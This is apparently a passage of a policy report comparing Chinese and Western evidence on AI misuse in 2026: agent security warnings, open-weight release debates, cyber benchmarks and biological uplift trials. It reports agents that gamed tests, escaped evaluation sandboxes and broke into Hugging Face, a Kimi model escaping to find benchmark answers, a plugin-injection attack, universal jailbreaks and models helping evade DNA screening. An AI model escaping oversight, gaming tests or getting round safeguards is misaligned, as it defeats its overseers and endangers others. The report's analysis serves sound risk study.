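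A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The title, apparently a play on the claw in the agent's name, drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times.

Most of these warnings are about harm to the person running the AI system, not misuse by that person. The ministry came closer to addressing misuse when it warned that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation.

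Attacks on agents and misuse are still related, because an attacker who hijacks an agent gains a capable tool on someone else's computer. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises a technical paper on a system called SkillJect. The paper tested attacks that hide malicious code in the plugins of coding agents. The disguised attacks succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a cruder version. CNCERT's concern about plugins therefore had a sound technical basis. But Concordia's account of the official warnings mentions no victims or losses, so the warnings are better evidence of the agencies' fears than of actual incidents.

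TC260 soon drafted a practice guide that covers OpenClaw from installation to removal, and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance began testing the cloud companies that host it. In the spring, TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. According to AI Safety in China, the report deals mainly with everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use.

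### How Chinese officials read events in America

Three American developments worried Chinese officials and experts more directly. The first was Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

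On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and its OpenAI rival, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as potentially serious threats to the computer systems behind China's essential services. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that he also called for strengthening AI security comprehensively.

Restricted access is a safeguard from an American company's perspective, but Chinese banks and power companies are unlikely to be among the registered users. They would face the risk of an attack without being able to use the same model to find their own flaws first. TC260 made a similar point in general terms the next day, writing in Framework 3.0 that uneven AI development upsets the balance of cybersecurity capability. The clause doesn't name a model, but it fits Mythos well.

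The second development was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Framework 3.0 almost certainly alludes to this in a box on unexpected behaviour. Without naming either company, TC260 describes models that tried to raise their test scores by exploiting flaws in the test environment, escaped isolation and then broke into real systems.

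A Chinese model also fits part of the description. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute and looked online for a benchmark's answers (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). TC260 therefore had reason to treat such escapes as a problem with advanced models in general, not just American ones.

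Nobody told the OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in is an example of loss of control. It still matters for misuse because the agents broke into a working technology company, whereas Chinese testers had been measuring agents on small simulated networks. A criminal with equally capable agents and no safeguards could presumably order a similar attack.

The third event concerned WeChat, the app that much of China uses for messages and payments. A small team of programmers in California announced that it had used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads itself from one victim to the next. According to an AFP report in Gulf News, the worm could easily have compromised millions of WeChat accounts if the team had released it. Framework 3.0 mentions attackers who build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. That description would cover such a worm, but it is too general to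 link to this case.

Of the three, the worm is the closest to misuse, since people deliberately used AI to build an attack tool. But those people were programmers, and they disclosed the worm instead of using it. AFP's report doesn't compare their work with what they could have done without AI, so the case shows that experts using AI can build a dangerous worm, but not how much AI would help a beginner.

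Xie Zongbo, a 42-year-old whom AFP interviewed in Shanghai, thought the news might even be "a good thing", because finding a weakness lets people fix it. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that such "warning shots", along with jumps in capability and the automation of AI research, had made AI a higher priority for Beijing. He said Beijing still sees AI as a technology that regulation can manage, like electricity or the car. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS saw a diplomatic benefit, as he thought China and the United States were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks.

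### The case for open weights

Most leading American developers keep their best models closed, while several Chinese developers publish theirs. Supporters of open release found their best example in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating it, the company found the more tightly restricted American models less useful for forensic work and turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

This is a real drawback of strict safeguards. An investigator has to examine malicious code and reconstruct an attack, and the safeguards may misclassify this work as preparation for another attack. Registration schemes such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's are one solution, but a company may not have registered before an emergency. Hugging Face is only one case, though, and it has far more AI expertise than most victims of hacking.

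GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody usually checks.

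China also has economic and diplomatic reasons to support open release. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and may improve the country's image, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models help spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. In July, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to narrow the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Strict limits on downloads would make that goal harder to achieve.

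### The case against

The main objection to open-weight releases is that developers cannot recall a published model and users can remove its safeguards. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites research from May 2026 showing that users can remove them "quickly and painlessly".

Attackers may not always need to remove a model's safeguards. According to NIST, the American standards agency, British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to develop attack code and carry out offensive operations, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers also found it much less capable at this work than the best closed models.

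That protection lasts only until the next release. Lawfare's commentators doubted that the Chinese government would long tolerate increasingly powerful models with removable safeguards, and predicted that the "golden age" of open weights would end. In July, analysts had similarly warned the South China Morning Post that a change in regulation might be imminent (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

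Tech Policy Press infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider the open distribution of those models an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but officials may instead have had no procedure for stopping a release in time.

### Three levels of dissemination risk

In a paper that Concordia AI summarised in the spring of 2026, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University's law school argued that open-source models did not yet urgently need regulation, but that this could change quickly, for example after a jump in capability. They wrote that China had no adequate way to assess the risks of these models, track their spread or check foreign ones for backdoors (hidden means of access or control).

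They would sort models by both ability and distribution:

| Dissemination risk | Which models belong there |
|---|---|
| Limited | Models with low capability or restricted distribution |
| Medium | Dual-use models whose distribution can still be controlled |
| High | Highly capable models that would pose serious threats if malicious people obtained them |

A permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, and give them common methods and standards.

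Unlike a capability score, the scheme accounts for how available a model is. A powerful model that ten vetted companies can use is much less available to criminals than the same model on a public website. A model can therefore move from the medium level to the high level on the day its developer publishes the weights, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The centre would have to assess models before release to make much difference. Concordia's summary does not mention a power to delay or block a release, which the centre would probably need if a developer disagreed with its assessment.

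On 30 September, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI published *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*, an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open release. In its other work that autumn, Concordia treated open release as something to manage rather than end. It had helped write a risk framework for open-weight models, and one of its researchers praised Z.AI for releasing a model cautiously.

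### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

That release was GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced on 14 August. It was arguably the jump in capability that Liao and Zhang had described as a possible reason for regulation. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier, and all of its gains come from further training. Z.AI wrote in the accompanying notes, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected".

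The increase was largest in exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack:

- On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, slightly above the best closed models.
- On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The two leading closed models scored above 76%.
- On ExploitGym, it completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, up from 39.

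Despite its surprise, Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the company had not planned for the model to get so much better at exploiting them as well. Finding flaws helps defenders, but a company that trains a model to find them should probably expect it to get better at exploiting them too.

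Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. A Concordia AI researcher said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they knew, Z.AI was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying an open release. The researcher took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

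Z.AI also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training still applies once someone downloads the model, and users can undo it with further training.

Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others. This rule could apply to a large cloud company, but it would not affect a criminal gang, which would ignore a licence anyway.

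The delay's effect is hard to judge. Z.AI's partners had a head start in looking for flaws, and the company launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan software, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). But many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a security update. The delay was most valuable as a chance to stop the release if the tests went badly, but Z.AI does not seem to have announced in advance which results would have made it do so.

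OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open models with near-frontier hacking abilities would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was not a neutral critic, since OpenAI sells closed models and had recently lost control of its own agents, but that does not make him wrong.

DeepLearning.AI's writers thought the alarm might be greater than the threat, because in the British and American tests Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. That is good evidence about Kimi K3 but little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3, according to Z.AI.

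### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, rather than only delaying its release. It announced the model in late October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. In *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

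Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to attack software rose steadily during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target.

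| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

This experiment is valuable because developers rarely publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safety measure. The cuts had a modest effect, removing 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points the new model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth.

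So much ability probably remained because breaking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. A model that can follow a large program, spot an error and test a fix already has most of what it needs to exploit the error. If so, developers cannot remove much more hacking ability by changing the training data without making the model worse at the programming that customers want.

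The test also made the task easier than it would be for many attackers, who have no hint and may not have the source code. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often real attacks would succeed, though still useful for comparing models.

By the standard Moonshot chose, the cuts made more difference than one would expect from the 9.5 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was slightly worse at this task than DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, but would have been better without the cuts. An attacker who could already download V4.1-Flash would gain little from Moonshot's release, at least in this kind of attack. Moonshot also wrote that its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

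Tse and colleagues recognised that a relative standard is weak because the baseline keeps rising. It can rise quickly. By Moonshot's own figures, the deliberately weakened model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

Removing training data is at least harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because restoring the missing skills requires supplying suitable material and training the model on it. For a model with nearly three trillion parameters, that takes a lot of computing power. That requirement would slow an amateur more than a state or a well-funded gang, and many attackers might not bother restoring the skills because the model still has so much ability without them.

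### The October export controls

The government had been considering its own limits, which would have ended open release outside China. In July, the commerce ministry consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign users' downloads of model weights and the transfer of important training data abroad. Foreign customers could still have used the models as online services, according to OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*.

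The draft rules China published in October targeted narrower technologies. They would ban the export of AI technology that generates malware or changes its form, and restrict the export of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The drafters cited the danger of someone using such technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries or core government systems. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced its new model.

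Concordia AI wrote in the headline of its 29 October briefing that the controls were "not the end of open weight". The reported terms support that reading, because they concern special-purpose tools and not general-purpose models. The boundary may still be hard to draw. GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model, but it is also very good at finding vulnerabilities, and Z.AI markets it partly for that purpose. Depending on how strictly officials read the terms, they could treat the model's weights as a restricted tool, or only a product such as OpenVuln.

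Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing misuse. They might keep Chinese attack tools away from foreign hackers, who could use them against targets in China or elsewhere. But they would not stop a criminal inside China from using the same tools, so China would also need domestic rules. Nor can they retrieve a model that people abroad have already downloaded, so China would need to check models before release.

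### Misuse that nobody sees

The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can break into a real company. But a single incident provides very little evidence about how often such things happen, and none of the events in this section began with a malicious person using an AI model to attack a victim.

Such attacks may be common or rare. An attack appears in the statistics only if someone notices it, works out that AI was involved and reports it. Working out that AI was involved may be the hardest step, because malicious code does not necessarily show who or what wrote it.

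Ten confirmed AI-assisted attacks in a year would imply a true total of 20 if investigators recognise half of all cases, but 1,000 if they recognise one in a hundred. No Chinese agency or laboratory appears to have published an estimate of the share they recognise. Without one, readers cannot tell from a count of known cases whether misuse is rising, because a higher count might only mean that investigators had become better at finding it.

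Open weights make the problem worse because developers are less able to monitor how these models are used, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* points out. Known misuse will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if attackers prefer open ones. Even a truthful report from a developer of open models that it had found almost no misuse would be weak evidence that its models were safe.

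The incidents that became public in 2026 were unusually easy to discover because OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the Californian programmers announced their own worm. Someone who used a downloaded model for extortion, however, would want to keep it secret.

Liao and Zhang's proposal to track the spread of open models would help a little. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 already lists more than 410,000 downloads in one month, three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. These numbers show that the model spread quickly, although one person or automated system may account for many downloads. They don't show what anyone used it for. Police and incident-response teams could learn more by recording which model an attacker used whenever they seize a computer or recover files, but only about the attackers they catch.

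## Biological misuse: Chinese and Western findings compared

Chinese and Western testers have studied biological misuse with exams, laboratory checks and expert judgement, and their findings are best compared within each type of evidence. Most of the Western evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, AI companies, and the American organisations RAND, SecureBio and Active Site.

### Exams and troubleshooting

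The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute wrote two private exams, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models did up to 60% better than the biologists in relative terms, which works out to a score of about 61%. On questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, which works out to roughly 83%.

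Every frontier model the institute tests now beats its experts at troubleshooting. In the Shanghai laboratory's tests, only two of 18 models were better than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and the better of the two led by less than seven percentage points. The date explains some of this difference, since the Shanghai laboratory tested no models released after 10 July 2025. The choice of models probably explains more, because the laboratory included some that run on a home computer, while the institute concentrates on the most capable. The tasks also differ, and finding a mistake hidden in a long protocol may be harder for a model than advising on a problem someone has already described.

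The biology section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. This result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the private question sets that the Shanghai laboratory could not use.

Testers on both sides have also found some questions too easy for the models they tested. Chen and colleagues found that every model they tested had passed the expert baseline on hazardous knowledge. A year later, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, concluded that many such questions are no longer informative. They found that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

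### Designs that reached the laboratory

The Beijing study, in which researchers built harmless stand-ins for four proteins from AI plans, has two close American counterparts.

For RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), researchers asked eight AI agents to design DNA, operate a benchtop synthesiser (a machine that makes short pieces of DNA) and write laboratory instructions. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) reports that the researchers then built one of the designs, for a harmless fluorescent protein, and put it into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light.

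RAND also showed that the protein worked, which goes a step further than the Beijing team's confirmation that it had made the intended DNA. But RAND's design came from an agent running o3, and models of that generation usually missed a step that the design needed, so the glowing bacteria probably show o3 at its best. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met all the scoring criteria.

SecureBio's ABC-Bench has the clearest comparison with human experts. Liu and colleagues gave eight models and a group of experienced biologists the same three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting a sequence past DNA screening, and programming a laboratory robot. The biologists had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. They averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 on the three tasks, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the first task, and two other models got perfect scores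 on the third. In three laboratory runs, a robot following code from OpenAI's o4-mini assembled the DNA correctly each time, with a human assistant passing error messages back to the model.

The experts' low scores may understate what a malicious biologist could do. The tasks required programming as well as biology, and some experts lost marks through coding errors. A malicious biologist could hire a programmer or spend more than an afternoon on the problem.

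The models tested in ABC-Bench did worst at evading DNA screening, while all 11 models in the Beijing team's test succeeded at it. The standards differed, since Liu and colleagues required a design in ABC-Bench to get past three kinds of screening and the Beijing team used one screening program.

The two studies' results also differ for Claude Opus 4.6. It refused every screening request in ABC-Bench, but in the Beijing study it was one of two models that also wrote fairly complete laboratory plans. The studies used different prompts and targets, which may explain the difference. If so, a model's refusal rate depends on how the requests are made, and a high rate in one study is weak evidence that the model will refuse in another.

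In all three projects, trained people did or supervised the physical work. None of them shows that a beginner could have done the same.

### What novices gained

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of that question. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants received no training in technique beyond safety and had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

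Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made the same comparison for work on a computer.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, of whom 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
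| Work | Five hands-on tasks that model the production of a virus | Eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |

In the laboratory trial, only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI got further in most of the intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

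In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices probably had longer. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so evidently many novices either used the models ineffectively or overruled good answers.

The British institute reports a gain between these two. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Most readers would take this to be a larger effect than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

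An obvious reading of these results is that AI helps people plan but cannot replace hands-on skill. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) comes close to this view when it suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This reading would also support the objection about practical skill that Qi Haotian and other Chinese scholars have had to answer.

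But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) complicated that reading. It re-examined the laboratory trial's notebooks and chat records for one task, in which participants chose pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them by hand. Only 29 people with AI had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, whereas the original coding suggested that 56 had chosen correctly. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that had made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

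Rodriguez and colleagues blame bad advice from the models for much of the failure. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so they think a new trial could find a larger gain. That seems likely, but nobody has run such a trial. By their own figures, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed in the lab, so practical skill mattered too.

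The institute says that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This may be because more motivated people use every resource more. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use of AI and success at growing cells.

### Safeguards that vary by company and by question

Western testers have found safeguards to be uneven, much as the Shanghai laboratory did in its refusal tests. In ABC-Bench, recent OpenAI and Anthropic models refused every screening request, while the open-weight Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 rarely refused. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also rarely refused, so a developer's nationality and whether its model is open or closed do not fully explain the difference.

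The British institute has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it has tested. Getting past the safeguards on biological requests took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. More capable models were not reliably better protected. The institute thinks the strength of the safeguards depends mainly on how much work a company has put into them.

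Refusals also hinder research. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on specialised biological software, and the closed models frequently declined tasks involving viral proteins. RAND's researchers warned in their DNA study that such refusals offer little reassurance, because the team had not seriously tried to get round them. Shanghai researchers did try to defeat biological safeguards in their 2026 study, and often succeeded.

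### Who gains most, according to the experts

Western experts are as divided as the Tsinghua essayists over which attackers to worry about. Bengio and colleagues describe an ongoing debate about whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or lets beginners attempt something new.

In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concluded from conversations with experts that AI agents could both lower the expertise needed to use biological design software and raise the worst harm that a skilled group could cause. The Chinese and foreign signatories of NTI's 2025 statement had expressed almost the same two concerns. Neither document contains new measurements, so the agreement shows little more than that experts share a view of the danger.

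Lee and colleagues' tests partly support both sides. AI agents could usually name suitable software for a given function, with many scoring around 80%, which might help a beginner. They did worse when they had to choose software for a realistic project, and they operated it unreliably. Giving them more biological detail did not consistently improve the results, which casts some doubt on the common assumption that trained people will gain most because they can ask better questions.

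The SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, are more worried about beginners. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Active Site's participants struggled with basic skills for eight weeks, which counts somewhat against this, though a determined person might practise for longer.

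### Where the two sides differ

Chinese researchers have published no comparable biological trial with human participants. In mid-2025, timing mostly explained this. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier Western studies had only eight to ten participants, and Active Site's trial was still running when the Shanghai report came out. Timing explains less now. Bengio and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and that researchers may risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties, which is why they use harmless substitute tasks. Chinese researchers could use the same substitutes, so the remaining gap probably reflects who has the money, the laboratory space and a reason to run a trial.

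Access to models also differs for institutional reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind assess their own models for biological risk before release. The British institute works with leading companies to test their safeguards by attacking them, and Active Site's participants used models without the usual classifiers. Outside testers in China have mostly used released models, but so have many in the West, and RAND's researchers frequently met refusals from closed models. With open-weight models, however, any competent laboratory can remove the refusals and measure the underlying capabilities. Chinese testers could do this more than they have.

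The difference in thresholds is the most revealing because the evidence behind them was similar. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for biological and chemical help, so it released the model with stricter protections. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning in the same field. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory had similar doubts about most of the models it tested, but it had no power over their developers.

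The American thresholds are only loosely binding, but a developer that has published one has to explain itself when a model approaches it. Three of the eight contributors to Tse and colleagues' framework came from Z.AI, but this does not commit the company to anything.

Western officials talk about AI and biology more openly than Chinese officials do. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), written for legislators, describes an open letter in which scientists and companies asked Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. In September, China's foreign ministry had avoided answering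 a direct question about AI and biology.

Chinese officials do not necessarily see less danger. TC260 had included biological weapons in its framework by 2024, and China's AI regulator issued its own warning about a month before MI5 did. The contrast is sharpest in diplomacy, where the two governments have different reasons to speak. US rules also still have gaps, despite American attention to the risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, one US policy does not prohibit purely computational work on new biological agents unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as certain countries.

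Western developers also have evidence from chats on their own services, which is hard to collect when a model is openly released. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research, as Gounder (2026) reports in *Anthropic report*. The company could find and block these chats because they ran on its own service. The cases fit the concern about skilled people better than the concern about amateurs, but five cases found by one company are not enough to show which concern is more justified.

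### Shared tests and shared people

The newsletter Import AI remarked on how closely the Shanghai laboratory's July 2025 report matched Western work. Despite their different political systems and cultures, both sides had found that AI posed some real risk from chemical and biological weapons. Their agreement makes the conclusion more likely to be true, because they are rivals with little reason to flatter each other.

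The report largely supports the common claim that the Chinese testers borrowed their methods from the West. Two of its main sources of biology questions, LAB-Bench and WMDP, are American, and any flawed question in them would mislead everyone who uses them. Chen and colleagues also cite RAND's 2024 study of biological attacks, OpenAI's early tests of whether its models help with biological threats, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and METR's work on company safety policies.

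Borrowing is less of a problem for the finding about knowledge. The British institute's questions are private, and the models it tested also beat the experts. The two sides therefore reached similar results with different questions, even if they tested some of the same models.

Chinese researchers also build their own tests. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed *ForesightSafety Bench*, a set of frontier-risk tests, at institutes in Beijing, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peking University's SPIKE-Bench is another. The Beijing laboratory study used its own design, although the screening program it tested came from an international organisation.

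The "Western" side is not entirely Western either. The writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua were senior advisers, and China nominated a member of the advisory panel. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, supports her argument by citing this report, which scientists at her own university helped review.

The American studies overlap too. Four of ABC-Bench's six authors also worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, which used ABC-Bench as one of its eight task sets. A fifth, Alex Kleinman, was a lead author on Active Site's trial. Rodriguez, who reanalysed that trial, also worked on RAND's study of biological software. Counting these papers as separate confirmations would therefore overstate the evidence. Some reuse of people and tests is inevitable in a field this small, and the researchers do check one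 another's work, as their disagreement over why novices failed shows.

The agreement between Chinese and Western findings about novices is less independent than their other agreements. Chinese testers have no trial of their own, so Chen and colleagues relied on earlier studies when they cautioned that a model's high exam scores might not mean it helps real people. Those studies were probably the RAND and OpenAI ones in their reference list. Bengio and colleagues say such early studies were small and quickly went out of date.

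## Cyber misuse: Chinese and Western findings compared

PACEbench, a paper by researchers in Shanghai, reported in October 2025 that AI models did not yet pose a general hacking threat. Six months later, a model took over a simulated company network in a British government test. The dates of the results explain much of the apparent disagreement.

| Period | Chinese results | British and American results |
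|---|---|---|
| July to October 2025 | Best CyBench score is 25%, then 40%; no model gets past an up-to-date firewall | GPT-5 solves 73.5% of CyBench, DeepSeek V3.1 40% |
| February 2026 | Best PACEbench score rises to 0.335 | The length of hacking task that models can complete is doubling every 4.7 months |
| April to May 2026 | Concordia AI reports better safeguards against misuse | Mythos Preview completes a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts; a newer version does so in 6 |
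| July to August 2026 | Concordia's risk indices rise severalfold | Kimi K3 completes the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts |
| October to December 2026 | Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 81% of its exploit tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 |

The one real conflict is in the first row, where testers got very different scores on the same benchmark.

### How fast the British results moved

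By late 2025, models could complete half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes. The Shanghai laboratory's July 2025 results were on a similar scale, since nearly all the puzzles its models solved had taken the fastest human under 11 minutes.

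In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even that faster trend. The newest estimates are very uncertain because the two models solved almost all of the longest tasks, so the test could not measure the length at which they begin to fail.

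The 32-step attack is a separate exercise on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

This network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, whereas some machines in PACEbench were behind firewalls. The British result therefore provides little evidence about whether models can get past good defences. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

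### What Mythos was better at

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. The American research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on both skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

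The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned.

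The count kept rising, and Epoch AI (2026) later put disclosures of serious vulnerabilities in July at about 2,500, five times the record before Mythos. It is still unclear how much of the increase came from better models and how much from more searching, though the distinction hardly matters to a company that has to install the patches.

GLM-5.3 has a narrow lead on CyberGym, in which a model receives a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash. Z.AI presented it as a test of finding flaws. In its review, Epoch AI suspects that leading models are close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym, so GLM-5.3's larger deficit on ExploitBench is probably a better guide to the remaining gap.

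### American tests of Chinese models

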